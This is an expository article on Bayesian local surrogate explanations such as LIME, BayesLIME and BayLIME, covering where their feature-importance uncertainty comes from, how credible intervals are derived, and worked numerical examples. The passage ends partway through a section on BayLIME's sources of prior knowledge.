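# Bayesian local surrogate models and the uncertainty of feature-importance explanations

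## What does a local surrogate explanation estimate, and why is the estimate uncertain?

A local surrogate model is a simple model, usually a linear one, that approximates a complicated machine-learning model near a single input. People use it to explain individual predictions, such as why a bank's model turned down one applicant. The explanation method treats the complicated model as a black box, which means it can run the model on any input and record the output but does not use the model's internals. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).

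LIME explains a prediction with a list of numbers, one per feature of the input. It estimates these numbers by regression on a random sample but reports no margin of error. Bayesian local surrogates treat each number as a quantity with a probability distribution and report a range for it. How useful the range is depends on two easily confused things: how precisely the sample determines the surrogate's coefficients, and how well those coefficients describe the black box.

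### LIME, step by step

LIME works with features that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels) in an image. It represents the input as a row of ones, one for each feature. Setting some of the ones to zero gives a perturbation, a copy of the input with the corresponding words deleted or patches greyed out. A common scheme sets each feature to zero independently with probability one half. LIME then runs the black box on the perturbation, which counts as one query, and records the output, typically the probability of one class.

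After n queries there are n rows of zeros and ones, with an output beside each. Rows that resemble the original input should count for more, so each gets a proximity weight, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/h²), where D is a distance between the input x and the perturbation z. The function that turns distance into weight is the kernel, and h is its width. LIME then looks for the coefficients φ that minimise

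Σ π(z) [f(z) − φᵀz]² + λ‖φ‖²

Here f(z) is the black box's output and φᵀz is the surrogate's prediction, the sum of the coefficients of the features that are on (plus an intercept, if z has an extra entry that is always one). The second term is a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. This problem has an exact solution:

φ̂ = (ZᵀWZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀWy

The rows of Z are the perturbations, the diagonal entries of W are the proximity weights, y is the list of outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The entries of φ̂ are the feature importances.

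In their version, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a few features with the lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero, then fit them by least squares. For numerical tables, LIME's default code divides each column into quartiles, and a feature is "on" when its value falls in the same quartile as the explained input's. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, give the code's other defaults as 5,000 perturbations and λ = 1, a penalty too small to matter unless the proximity weights are tiny.

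Suppose a spam filter returns 0.9 for a message that contains both "free" and "prize", and 0.1 for any other message. The message "free prize" has only four possible perturbations, counting the message itself. If all four are weighted equally and the penalty is negligible, the surrogate has a coefficient of 0.4 for each word and an intercept of −0.1.

| Words kept | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
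| free, prize | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| free | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| prize | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| neither | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The surrogate is off by 0.2 on every row, including the message itself. More queries would not reduce this error because every row has already been queried.

KernelSHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the same regression with different weights to estimate Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is switched on, taken over all possible orders of switching the features on one at a time. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns exactly these values if it has no penalty and the weight of a perturbation with |z| of d features on is (d − 1) / [C(d, |z|) · |z| · (d − |z|)], where C(d, |z|) is the number of ways to choose |z| features out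 of d. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, which forces the surrogate to be exact at those two points. In the spam example, each word has a Shapley value of 0.4, and the two values add up to the 0.8 by which the words together raise the score. An exact calculation needs all 2ᵈ on/off patterns, so with many features KernelSHAP also has to use a sample. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, classes KernelSHAP as a special case of LIME's regression and notes that different kernels yield different attributions.

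### One defendant, two rankings

A bare list of coefficients doesn't show how uncertain they are. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from COMPAS, a dataset with the criminal history and demographic attributes of 6,172 defendants and a label for rearrest within two years. The paper uses LIME to explain the prediction for one defendant twice, first with 100 perturbations and then with 2,000. The two lists disagreed about which features mattered, and a reader couldn't have predicted this from the first list alone.

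BayesLIME, their Bayesian version of LIME, puts an interval around each coefficient. At 100 perturbations the intervals overlapped, so it was unclear which feature came first. At 2,000 they had narrowed enough to show that "Female" was the most important. (In a later talk, Slack (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations For ML*, labels the smaller run as 200 perturbations. The lesson is the same.)

An explanation may use only 100 queries because each query takes time. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 perturbations in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took around ten minutes. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) found that LIME's running time grew in proportion to the number of queries, and that a limit of 20 seconds allowed about 100. Three runs of that size on the same photograph of a Bernese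 mountain dog highlighted noticeably different patches.

Small samples do not always cause this problem, and COMPAS data do not inherently produce unstable explanations. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, trained a random forest to mimic the COMPAS risk scores and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants. The same five features, including race and age, came up consistently.

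### Where the uncertainty comes from

At least four different things can make a coefficient doubtful, and an interval may account for some of them and ignore the rest.

The most visible source of uncertainty is the random choice of perturbations. If the sample in the spam example contained only "free prize", "free" and the empty message, the regression would give "free" a coefficient of 0 and "prize" a coefficient of 0.8. It would also fit those three rows perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the problem. The size of this effect varies greatly at ordinary sample sizes. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained 120 predictions of an income classifier with 5,000 perturbations each and repeated the runs with fresh random draws. The results were fairly steady, with the coefficient for age typically moving by about 0.4% of the total attribution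 and a median rank correlation of 0.944 between two runs' orderings. On images, Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, show two runs of 16,384 perturbations each whose explanations had a Jaccard similarity (shared features divided by all features in either) below 0.4.

The difference lies largely in the weights. Tan and colleagues use a kernel of width 0.25 on the number of missing superpixels. With 20 superpixels, removing one cuts the weight to about one ten-millionth, and removing half cuts it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. If a coin toss decides whether each superpixel stays, at least 19 of the 20 remain in only about 2 of every 100,000 draws, so most runs of 16,384 draws would contain no such perturbation. The penalty then outweighs the data and pushes the coefficients towards zero. The number of perturbations can therefore be a poor guide to how much information the regression has.

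Misfit is the part of the black box's behaviour that the surrogate cannot represent, however many queries it gets. The 0.2 errors in the table are misfit. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation, and that the features themselves cannot capture some behaviour. For example, switching patches of an image on and off cannot reveal that a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone. In Patel's runs, the median R², the share of the weighted variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduced, was 0.545. The coefficients were quite repeatable even though the surrogate typically missed nearly half of that variation.

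A surrogate can also fit worst near the point it is meant to explain. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted logistic surrogates to a small neural network around 50 points and compared each surrogate with the network on new perturbations. The mean squared difference between their probabilities was 0.109 close to the explained point and 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, because only 4.3% of the perturbations landed close by. Burger chose points on the network's decision boundary, where its output changes fast, so these are hard cases, but they are also cases in which someone is likely to want an explanation.

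Reruns of a local surrogate disagree because the linear model can't fit the black box exactly, and each random sample reflects the misfit differently. If the black box were exactly linear in its on/off features, any sample with enough distinct rows would recover its coefficients, and reruns would agree apart from the small effect of the penalty. Slack and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 LIME runs on each of two artificial functions, with 25 and with 250 perturbations. The results varied more with fewer perturbations, and more on the curved function than on the straight one.

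The estimate also depends on the analyst's choice of kernel and perturbation scheme. In the spam example, if the weight is multiplied by a quarter for each missing word, both coefficients rise from 0.4 to 0.64, and they approach 0.8 as the kernel narrows further. Each value is correct for its kernel. Garreau and von Luxburg show that for some kernel widths the coefficient of a tabular feature cancels to zero, and they had already warned in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) that poor parameter choices can make LIME miss important features. The default width for tables is √(0.75d), which gives a weight of about 0.51 to a perturbation with every feature off, so the surrogate is hardly local.

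The perturbation scheme matters as much. Zhang and colleagues built artificial data in which a decision tree split the inputs into six regions, each with its own three relevant features. At one test point, LIME's default sampling picked out the features that the tree used for its splits. When they reduced the sampling spread to a tenth, LIME picked out the three locally relevant features instead. Burger's second comparison measured the effect of the scheme against that of random redrawing, using 250 predictions from another income classifier. Redrawing the perturbations from the same local pool of real records changed the top feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling all the columns of that pool, which breaks up the correlations between features, changed it in 20%. Switching to LIME's own generator changed it in 90%. That generator differs from the pool in several ways at once, so the last figure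 cannot be attributed to any single choice, but it is far higher than the 8% from redrawing alone. There is still no accepted rule for making these choices. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes both the sampling distribution and the definition of locality in LIME as heuristic.

Finally, the black box may itself be random, if it draws random numbers when it makes a prediction. It then makes sense to explain its average output. This source of uncertainty is often absent, since a trained random forest, for example, always returns the same output for the same input. Tabular LIME produces similar variation even with a deterministic model, because it switches a feature off by giving it a random value from another quartile. Two perturbations with identical zeros and ones can therefore get different outputs, and in the regression this variation is indistinguishable from noise.

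Published lists divide the sources of uncertainty differently. The early list by Zhang and colleagues gives three: sampling variance, sensitivity to parameters such as sample size and sampling spread, and variation between inputs in how credible the explanations make the model look. They did observe the third on newsgroup posts, where LIME picked sensible words for one document and uninformative ones for another, but it is a difference between inputs rather than uncertainty about any one coefficient. Their list also omits misfit. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) lists finite samples, random sampling, the surrogate's approximation error (misfit) and noise in the model's predictions, but not the choice of kernel.

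### What an interval is an interval for

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the coefficients before any query, and updates it with the black box's answers to get a posterior. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the coefficient with 95% probability, given the prior, the answers and the assumed form of the errors. A 95% confidence interval, which is non-Bayesian, comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the fixed true value in 95% of repeated samples, but the procedure does not assign a probability to any single interval.

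Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the target value, and 95% intervals are calibrated if their coverage is 95%. Credible intervals are not guaranteed to be calibrated, because the prior or the error model may be wrong. Checking their calibration requires deciding what the target is and counting how many intervals contain it.

One candidate is the set of infinite-sample coefficients, the values that φ̂ would reach with unlimited perturbations from the same sampling scheme. Leaving the penalty aside, they are

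φ* = (E[π(z) zzᵀ])⁻¹ E[π(z) z f(z)]

which is the earlier solution with averages over all possible perturbations in place of sums over a sample. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that tabular LIME's coefficients do settle around such a vector when the black box is bounded and there is no penalty. Slack and colleagues adopt this target. By "true" feature importance they mean the best-fitting linear model under LIME's or KernelSHAP's weights, and they approximate it with 10,000 perturbations.

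The other candidate is the black box's actual local behaviour, meaning how the output changes when this feature of this input changes. For a linear black box the two nearly coincide, since Garreau and von Luxburg found LIME's coefficients to be proportional to the model's gradient. When the surrogate doesn't fit the black box exactly, the two differ, and the width of an interval for the infinite-sample coefficients doesn't measure by how much. Slack and colleagues prove that uncertainty about the importances shrinks to zero as the number of perturbations grows, while a separate error term converges to the surrogate's misfit. In the spam example with equal weights, unlimited queries would narrow the interval for "free" to a single point at 0.4, the infinite-sample coefficient, yet deleting "free" from the message lowers the filter's score by 0.8.

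## How does Bayesian regression put credible intervals on feature importances?

BayesLIME keeps LIME's perturbations, proximity weights and linear surrogate. It adds a prior for the coefficients and an assumption about how the black box's outputs scatter around the surrogate's predictions. With these additions, a single run yields a probability distribution for every feature importance. BayesSHAP does the same for KernelSHAP, using Shapley weights instead of distance-based ones.

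### The assumptions

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Should I Trust You?*, the original version of *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, write the black box's output on a perturbation z as

f(z) = φᵀz + ε,  ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z))

The error ε is the gap between the output and the surrogate's prediction. It follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²/π(z), where σ² is an unknown constant and π(z) is the proximity weight. The typical error is therefore about twice as large for a perturbation with a weight of 1/4 as for one with a weight of 1.

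Both φ and σ² are unknown, so both need a prior:

φ | σ² ~ N(0, σ²I)

σ² ~ Inv-χ²(n₀, σ₀²)

Under the first prior, the coefficients are independent and each probably lies within a few multiples of σ of zero. The second prior is a scaled inverse chi-square distribution, a standard choice for an unknown variance. It has the same effect as n₀ earlier observations with an average squared error of σ₀². Slack and colleagues set both n₀ and σ₀² to 10⁻⁶, so this prior has almost no effect. The prior on the coefficients matters more, as the example below shows. An analyst who already knows something about the black box could centre it somewhere other than zero.

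Slack and colleagues set the prior variance to σ² "to induce sparsity", but a normal prior pulls coefficients towards zero without setting any to exactly zero. To get a short explanation, they suggest running a lasso first, as LIME does, and fitting the Bayesian regression to the features it selects. The intervals are then calculated as though those features had been chosen in advance. Another set of perturbations might have led the lasso to select different features, and the intervals don't include that uncertainty.

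### From LIME's loss to an interval

By Bayes' rule, the posterior density is proportional to the prior density times the density of the observed outputs. The normal densities are exponentials, so multiplying them adds their exponents. The part that contains φ is

−(1/2σ²) · [ Σ π(z) (f(z) − φᵀz)² + ‖φ‖² ]

The expression in brackets is LIME's loss with the penalty λ set to 1, so the coefficients with the highest posterior density minimise that loss for any value of σ².

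To get the rest of the distribution, take n queries and write Z, W and y for the perturbations, weights and outputs, as in LIME's solution. Completing the square turns the bracket into (φ − φ̂)ᵀV⁻¹(φ − φ̂) + ns², where

V = (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹

φ̂ = V ZᵀWy

s² = (1/n) · [ (y − Zφ̂)ᵀW(y − Zφ̂) + φ̂ᵀφ̂ ]

For a given σ², this is a normal distribution for φ with mean φ̂ and covariance σ²V. The leftover term ns² determines the posterior for σ², which is again a scaled inverse chi-square distribution, now with n degrees of freedom and scale s². (Statisticians call a prior conjugate if, as here, the posterior belongs to the same family.) Averaging over the possible values of σ² gives the distribution of a single coefficient, a Student's t distribution with n degrees of freedom:

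φⱼ ~ tₙ(φ̂ⱼ, s²Vⱼⱼ)

Student's t looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails. The extra weight in the tails accounts for σ² being an estimate too. The 95% credible interval is

φ̂ⱼ ± t* · s · √Vⱼⱼ

where t* is 2.78 for 4 queries and 1.98 for 100, and approaches 1.96 as n grows. Slack and colleagues find the interval by drawing 10,000 samples from the posterior, which gives the same answer apart from a small simulation error.

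The centre of the interval, φ̂, is exactly the ridge estimate that LIME would report for the same perturbations with λ = 1. The Bayesian step only adds the interval's width. If a BayesLIME explanation is better than a LIME explanation, the improvement must therefore come from using that width, for example to decide whether to run more queries or which ones to run.

BayesSHAP matches its original method less closely. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, KernelSHAP's regression has no penalty, whereas the prior in BayesSHAP acts as a penalty of 1. That penalty could be very large relative to the data. If 20 features are switched on or off by coin tosses, the average Shapley weight is about six millionths, excluding the two patterns with infinite weight. A hundred queries then have a total weight below 0.001, and the prior would shrink every coefficient almost to zero. An implementation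 can avoid this by drawing perturbations in proportion to their Shapley weights and then counting each one equally. It also has to handle the two infinite weights separately, because the formula for V requires finite weights.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose a black box has two on/off features and returns 0.1 when both are off, 0.4 when only the first is on, 0.3 when only the second is on, and 0.9 when both are on. An analyst queries each pattern 25 times, for 100 queries in all, and gives each query a weight of 1. The analyst codes "off" as −0.5 and "on" as +0.5, and subtracts the mean output, 0.425, from every output, so that the regression needs no intercept. Ordinary least squares then gives coefficients of 0.45 for the first feature and 0.35 for the second.

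| Features on | Output | Output minus mean | Least-squares prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 | −0.325 | −0.400 | +0.075 |
| first | 0.4 | −0.025 | 0.050 | −0.075 |
| second | 0.3 | −0.125 | −0.050 | −0.075 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.400 | +0.075 |

The residuals come entirely from an interaction. Switching on the first feature adds 0.3 when the second is off and 0.6 when the second is on, but a linear surrogate has only one coefficient for the first feature in both cases.

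For the Bayesian version, each feature contributes 100 × 0.5² = 25 to ZᵀWZ, and the off-diagonal entries cancel. Adding the identity matrix makes the diagonal 26, so both diagonal entries of V are 1/26. For the first feature, ZᵀWy is 11.25, and φ̂ is 11.25/26 ≈ 0.433. For the second it is 8.75/26 ≈ 0.337. The weighted squared residuals now add up to 0.5745 and the squared coefficients to 0.3005, so

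s² = (0.5745 + 0.3005)/100 = 0.00875

Each interval's half-width is 1.984 × √(0.00875/26) ≈ 0.036. The interval is therefore 0.433 ± 0.036 for the first feature, or about 0.396 to 0.469, and 0.337 ± 0.036 for the second.

The prior makes both estimates smaller than the least-squares values. Atkeson (1997), in a survey of locally weighted learning, describes a ridge penalty as "fake" data added to the real data. Here, the prior has the same effect as one extra query per feature, with that feature set to 1, the others set to 0, an output of 0 and a weight of 1. Since the real data provide 25 units of evidence per feature and the prior adds one, the prior multiplies each coefficient by 25/26. It also widens the interval, since the squared coefficients make up about a third of s². The textbook least-squares interval would be 0.450 ± 0.030. Even after 100 queries of a two-feature model, the prior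 shifts the estimate by about half the margin of error.

The coding of the features hardly matters in this case. The Python explanation library tint keeps the features as zeros and ones and adds an intercept, which the prior shrinks along with the other coefficients. Its formulas also give 0.433 ± 0.036 on the same 100 queries. Its sampling step is less precise, because by default it draws only as many posterior samples as there were queries. With 100 draws, the reported width would typically vary by about a tenth between calls on identical data. The library also has an option without the penalty, which removes the identity matrix from V but still adds the squared coefficients to s². In the example, this option would give ±0.037, while least squares gives ±0.030.

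### Noise that is really misfit

The black box in the example is deterministic, so all 25 queries of a pattern return the same output, and one query of each pattern is enough to know the whole function. The best linear coefficient for the first feature is exactly 0.45. The formulas still give an interval because the model assumes that every residual is an independent random draw. The 25 identical residuals of +0.075 for "both" therefore count as 25 separate pieces of evidence about σ², even though they are the same misfit repeated 25 times.

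The interval is still meaningful, because LIME draws its perturbations at random and the four patterns would not come up exactly 25 times each. If coin tosses decided which features were on, the least-squares coefficient would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.015, giving a margin of ±0.030. The residuals measure how far the outputs are from a straight line, and this determines how much the fitted line moves when the mix of patterns changes. The noise assumption therefore stands in for the randomness of the perturbations, and in this simple case it gives a margin of about the right size. Slack and colleagues plot the same result for the two artificial functions on which they ran LIME 1,000 times. The 95% region from one BayesLIME run captured the spread of the 1,000 LIME explanations well.

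The substitute works less well as a description of the black box. Switching off the first feature lowers the output by 0.6 if the second feature is on and by 0.3 if it is off. The interval from 0.396 to 0.469 is for the average of these two effects. It contains that average, 0.45, but neither 0.6 nor 0.3.

The widths also give little information about individual features. V depends only on the perturbations and their weights, so an analyst could compute it before querying the black box. The outputs affect the widths only through s, which all the features share. Slack and colleagues note that the variance is similar for all features when coin tosses switch them on and off. Suppose the example had a third feature that the black box ignored. With the same number of queries spread evenly over the patterns, its coefficient would be zero and its interval would be as wide as the other two. Its effect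 is zero in every context, while theirs depends on which other feature is on, so a wide interval can't show which feature is hard to summarise with a single number.

### Where the noise was real

Slack and colleagues take the form of their posterior from *Locally Weighted Bayesian Regression* (Moore, 1995), which predates the explanation methods. Moore and Schneider, in *Memory-based Stochastic Optimization*, used the same technique to tune industrial processes with noisy results and expensive experiments. They fitted a polynomial around the point of interest, weighted past experiments by distance, and obtained a t distribution with a ridge-like mean for the coefficients. They valued the approach partly because it still works with fewer data points than coefficients. In that case, the posterior leaves some coefficients almost unconstrained, but others may be precise enough to act on. BayesLIME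 has the same property, so it can return intervals for a 20-feature explanation after ten queries.

In their simulations, Moore and Schneider added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to functions with outputs between 0 and 1, so repeating an experiment produced new information. A deterministic classifier gives the same output when a query is repeated, which is the main difference between using the technique in factories and using it for explanations.

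The two versions also differ in what a weight means. In BayesLIME, a perturbation with weight 0.1 counts as a full observation whose error has ten times the variance. For Moore and Schneider it would count as a tenth of an observation, because their degrees of freedom grow with the total weight of the data, not the number of points. Ting, D'Souza and colleagues (2008), in *A Bayesian Approach to Empirical Local Linearization For Robotics*, used the same two families of priors as BayesLIME to estimate how a robot arm's hand moves when its seven joints turn. They too divided the squared errors by the total weight. The conventions agree if every weight is 1. With small or uneven weights, BayesLIME divides by a larger number and gets a smaller s², which can make its intervals too narrow. Its convention would be right if the surrogate's squared error grew in inverse proportion to the weight, but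 a black box may not behave that way.

Ting and colleagues inferred the kernel's width from the data along with the coefficients. They warned that this requires some prior belief about the noise level, because otherwise one can't tell noise from structure in the data. BayesLIME avoids the problem by taking the kernel as given and treating all the structure that a linear surrogate misses as noise.

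### Predicting the next output

The posterior for the coefficients also provides a distribution for the black box's output on a perturbation it hasn't seen yet. The surrogate's prediction φᵀz has variance σ²zᵀVz, because the coefficients are uncertain, and the error term adds a further σ². Averaging over σ² as before gives

ŷ(z) ~ tₙ(φ̂ᵀz, (zᵀVz + 1)s²)

The variance of this distribution is (zᵀVz + 1)s² · n/(n − 2). Of the two terms in the parentheses, only the first shrinks with more data. Slack and colleagues use this variance to choose which perturbations to query.

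In the example, the predictive interval for the pattern with both features on is 0.81 ± 0.19 after adding back the mean. The error term accounts for 98% of the variance and the uncertainty of the coefficients for only 2%. The interval is this wide even though the black box has already returned 0.9 for this pattern 25 times. The predictive distribution contains only what the linear surrogate can express about the output, so it does not use the known answer.

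The model assumes an error variance of σ²/π(z), but the predictive distribution uses σ², as if every new perturbation had a weight of 1. For a distant perturbation with weight 1/4, the model's assumption would replace the 1 in the formula with 4 and roughly double the width of the interval. Anyone implementing the formula also needs to check the definition of s². Chugh and colleagues, who use the same regression in their 2026 method EAGLE, define s² without dividing by n. Their posterior for σ² includes the missing division, but their predictive distribution doesn't, so its variance as printed is n times too large.

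### Error uncertainty

Slack and colleagues also wanted a single number for how well the surrogate fits the black box. They start from the posterior distribution of the error,

ε ~ tₙ(0, s²)

and report its density at zero, which they write as P(ε = 0). They call this the error uncertainty, although higher values mean a better fit. The idea is that if the surrogate fits well, s is small and the distribution has a tall, narrow peak at zero. If the black box is strongly curved around the input, the distribution is wide and low.

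P(ε = 0) is the probability density of ε at zero, the height of the curve at that point, so it can exceed 1. It is not the probability that ε is exactly zero, which is zero for any continuous quantity. The density is approximately 0.4/s for a large number of queries, and it is 4.25 in the example.

A density has units, so it depends on the scale of the output. If the black box output percentages from 0 to 100 instead of probabilities from 0 to 1, the errors would be 100 times larger and the density would fall from 4.25 to 0.0425, though the surrogate would be no worse. The same problem arises when an analyst compares two inputs in the same units. If the four outputs in the example were 100 times closer together, the density would rise to 425, though the interaction would be just as large relative to the effects of the features. A nearly constant black box can therefore get an excellent score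 even when the surrogate explains little of the variation. R² doesn't have this weakness, because least squares reproduces 93.5% of the variation in the example on any scale.

The density also depends on the proximity weights. Suppose all the weights in the example were 0.1. Least squares would give the same coefficients as before, but the prior would count for ten times as much relative to the data and would shrink the coefficients to 0.32 and 0.25. The surrogate's typical prediction error would grow from 0.076 to 0.111. Its score, the density at zero, would still improve from 4.25 to 7.4, because the smaller weights shrink the squared errors in s² while the formula still divides by 100.

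Given these examples, the number can be used to track the progress of one explanation as queries accumulate, but only if the output, kernel and sampling scheme stay the same. It is not safe for ranking explanations of different inputs, and there is no threshold above which an explanation is good.

### What more queries do

The interval for a coefficient and the density of the error respond differently to more data. In the two-feature example, with equal numbers of queries for each pattern and all weights equal to 1, the formulas give:

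| Queries per pattern | First feature, 95% interval | s | Density of the error at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.225 ± 0.422 | 0.215 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 0.433 ± 0.036 | 0.094 | 4.3 |
| 2,500 | 0.450 ± 0.003 | 0.075 | 5.3 |

The interval's width shrinks towards zero, roughly halving each time the number of queries quadruples. The estimate approaches 0.45 as the data outweigh the prior. But s settles at 0.075, the size of the misfit, and the density at zero at about 5.3.

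In the top row, the interval includes zero even though one query per pattern has already revealed the whole function. The Bayesian formula is very conservative here because the prior has halved the coefficient and four residuals give a poor estimate of σ². This is more reasonable in a real explanation with 20 features, where nobody queries all of the about one million patterns.

Slack and colleagues prove the general result by writing the outputs as Zφ* + ε, where φ* is the true coefficients, and letting the errors average out. For a deterministic black box, the errors average out because of how φ* is defined, not because they are random. φ* is the best weighted fit to infinitely many samples, and the errors left by such a fit have no weighted correlation with the features. The proof is therefore sound for this target.

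### An earlier surrogate with several lines

A single straight line is not the only Bayesian surrogate available. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models*, had already approximated a black box with a mixture of many linear regressions. Each regression covers a group of inputs and has its own coefficients and its own error variance:

y ~ Σ πⱼ N(xᵀβⱼ, σⱼ²)

Here πⱼ is the share of the j-th regression, not a proximity weight. The model infers the number of regressions from the data, up to a maximum, using a Dirichlet process prior that favours a few large groups but allows for more. The explanation for an input is the list of coefficients of the regression it belongs to. The coefficients have an elastic net prior, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties in a balance that can differ between groups. Guo and colleagues chose this prior because neighbouring pixels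 in an image are often highly correlated, and they wanted the model to keep or drop them together.

This approach deals with misfit by adding lines, whereas BayesLIME would enlarge s. Guo and colleagues found that it picked out influential image regions well. For 10,000 images per dataset, they kept only the segments an explanation ranked highest, blanked out the rest and ran the black box again. With ten segments left in each ImageNet photograph, the VGG16 image classifier recognised the correct class in 85.6% of cases when the mixture chose the segments, 66.05% when LIME did and 14.20% when SHAP did. On MNIST, a set of small handwritten-digit images, the mixture scored 100% and LIME 99.95%. The paper gives confidence intervals for the classifier's probabilities in this test but none for the feature importances, although the fitted posterior would have provided them.

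The richer mixture model has no closed-form posterior, so Guo and colleagues sampled from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that take many small random steps through the possible parameter values. One explanation took 37.5 seconds for MNIST and 139.2 seconds for ImageNet, and approximating a whole digit classifier took 105 minutes. Slack and colleagues report 20.3 seconds for BayesLIME and 21.1 seconds for BayesSHAP on ImageNet with the same VGG16 classifier. They also note that the mixture becomes similar to their own model if it has only one component.

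They say they ran the comparison under the same conditions, but their time for the mixture, 139.2 seconds, is identical to the one Guo and colleagues had published. They may have copied it instead of measuring it again. If so, the hardware could differ and the sevenfold gap is only a rough guide, though BayesLIME is still clearly faster. With 20 superpixels, its regression comes down to inverting a matrix with about 20 rows, which takes a fraction of a millisecond, so nearly all of its 20 seconds must go to other work, such as the queries. Computing the intervals therefore adds almost no time to an ordinary LIME explanation.

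## What changes when the prior carries real knowledge about the model?

BayesLIME centres its prior on zero for every feature and every black box, so each explanation starts without any knowledge of the model. BayLIME, a separate method by Zhao and colleagues despite the similar name, starts from an estimate the analyst already has. This estimate might come from explanations of similar inputs or from another explanation tool. BayLIME changes LIME's coefficients themselves rather than adding an interval to them, as BayesLIME does.

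### A weighted sum of two estimates

BayLIME keeps LIME's perturbations, proximity weights and linear surrogate. Its prior is

φ ~ N(μ₀, λ⁻¹I)

Here μ₀ is the list of prior estimates, one per feature, and λ is the prior's precision, which is one divided by its variance. α is the precision of the surrogate's error on a perturbation with a weight of 1. In LIME's loss, λ stood for the ridge penalty, but in BayLIME λ/α acts as the penalty. BayesLIME's prior is the special case with μ₀ = 0 and λ = α.

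Multiplying the prior by the density of the black box's outputs gives a posterior with the exponent

−½ · [ α Σ π(z) (f(z) − φᵀz)² + λ‖φ − μ₀‖² ]

The posterior mean μₙ is the φ at which the derivative is zero, so

(λI + αZᵀWZ) μₙ = λμ₀ + αZᵀWy

The weighted least-squares estimate from the same queries, φ_LS, satisfies ZᵀWy = ZᵀWZ φ_LS. Substituting this gives

μₙ = (λI + αZᵀWZ)⁻¹ (λμ₀ + αZᵀWZ φ_LS)

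This is a weighted sum of the prior estimate and the data estimate. The posterior covariance is (λI + αZᵀWZ)⁻¹.

The formula is easier to read with a single feature. Suppose every query has the same weight w and the feature's values have mean 0 and variance 1, so that their squares add up to about n. Then

μₙ = [λ / (λ + αwn)] · μ₀ + [αwn / (λ + αwn)] · φ_LS

and the posterior variance is 1/(λ + αwn). For a superpixel that a coin toss switches on or off, the squares add up to only about n/2, so n/2 replaces n.

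Suppose income has an importance of 0.20 in explanations of similar loan applicants. The surrogate's typical error is 0.2, so α is 25. Sixteen new queries, each with a weight of 0.5, give a least-squares estimate of 0.50, and αwn is 200. The table shows the result for different values of λ. The last row is for 160 queries, assuming the least-squares estimate stays at 0.50.

| λ | Queries | Estimate | 95% interval |
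|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.500 | ±0.139 |
| 100 | 16 | 0.400 | ±0.113 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 0.250 | ±0.057 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.200 | ±0.062 |
| 1,000 | 160 | 0.400 | ±0.036 |

Raising λ from 100 to 1,000 halves the width of the interval without any new queries. The posterior precision is λ + αwn, so a larger λ increases it just as more queries would. Without a prior, the analyst would need 96 queries to get an interval as narrow as ±0.057.

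The interval also hides disagreement between the prior and the data. With λ at 1,000, the prior alone puts the coefficient between 0.14 and 0.26, while the data alone put it between 0.36 and 0.64. These ranges don't overlap, yet the combined interval, 0.250 ± 0.057, is narrower than either.

### Three settings

BayLIME has three settings, which differ in how much the analyst supplies.

| Setting | μ₀ | λ | α |
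|---|---|---|---|
| No prior knowledge | zero | fitted | fitted |
| Partial | supplied | supplied | fitted |
| Full | supplied | supplied | supplied |

With no prior knowledge, BayLIME sets λ and α to the values that maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over the prior distribution of the coefficients. No formula gives these values directly, so the algorithm starts from a guess, computes the posterior, updates both values and repeats until they converge. The standard updates are λ = γ/‖μₙ‖² and α = (n − γ)/R, where R is the weighted sum of squared residuals and γ is roughly the number of coefficients that the data, rather than the prior, determine.

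In the partial setting, only α is updated this way. If the supplied prior pulls the surrogate away from the data, the residuals grow and the fitted α falls, which gives the new queries even less weight. In the full setting, the width of the interval doesn't depend on the black box's outputs. In both settings, the interval is never wider than the one from the prior alone, however badly the surrogate fits.

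Software implementations of BayLIME can omit the most important part of the method, the prior mean μ₀. VisuaLIME, a Python implementation of LIME, includes regressors for BayLIME's partial and full settings. The partial regressor fixes λ and the full one also fixes α, but the documentation lists no parameter for μ₀. Both extend a scikit-learn regression whose prior is centred at zero. A user who picks the full setting therefore gets ordinary ridge regression with a penalty of λ/α, and no prior estimate of any feature's importance.

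### Where the prior estimates come from

Zhao and colleagues tried three sources of prior knowledge. The simplest is a set of earlier LIME explanations of similar inputs. They averaged each feature's importance over the set to get μ₀ and based λ on the number of inputs in it. They acknowledge having no rigorous definition of "similar".

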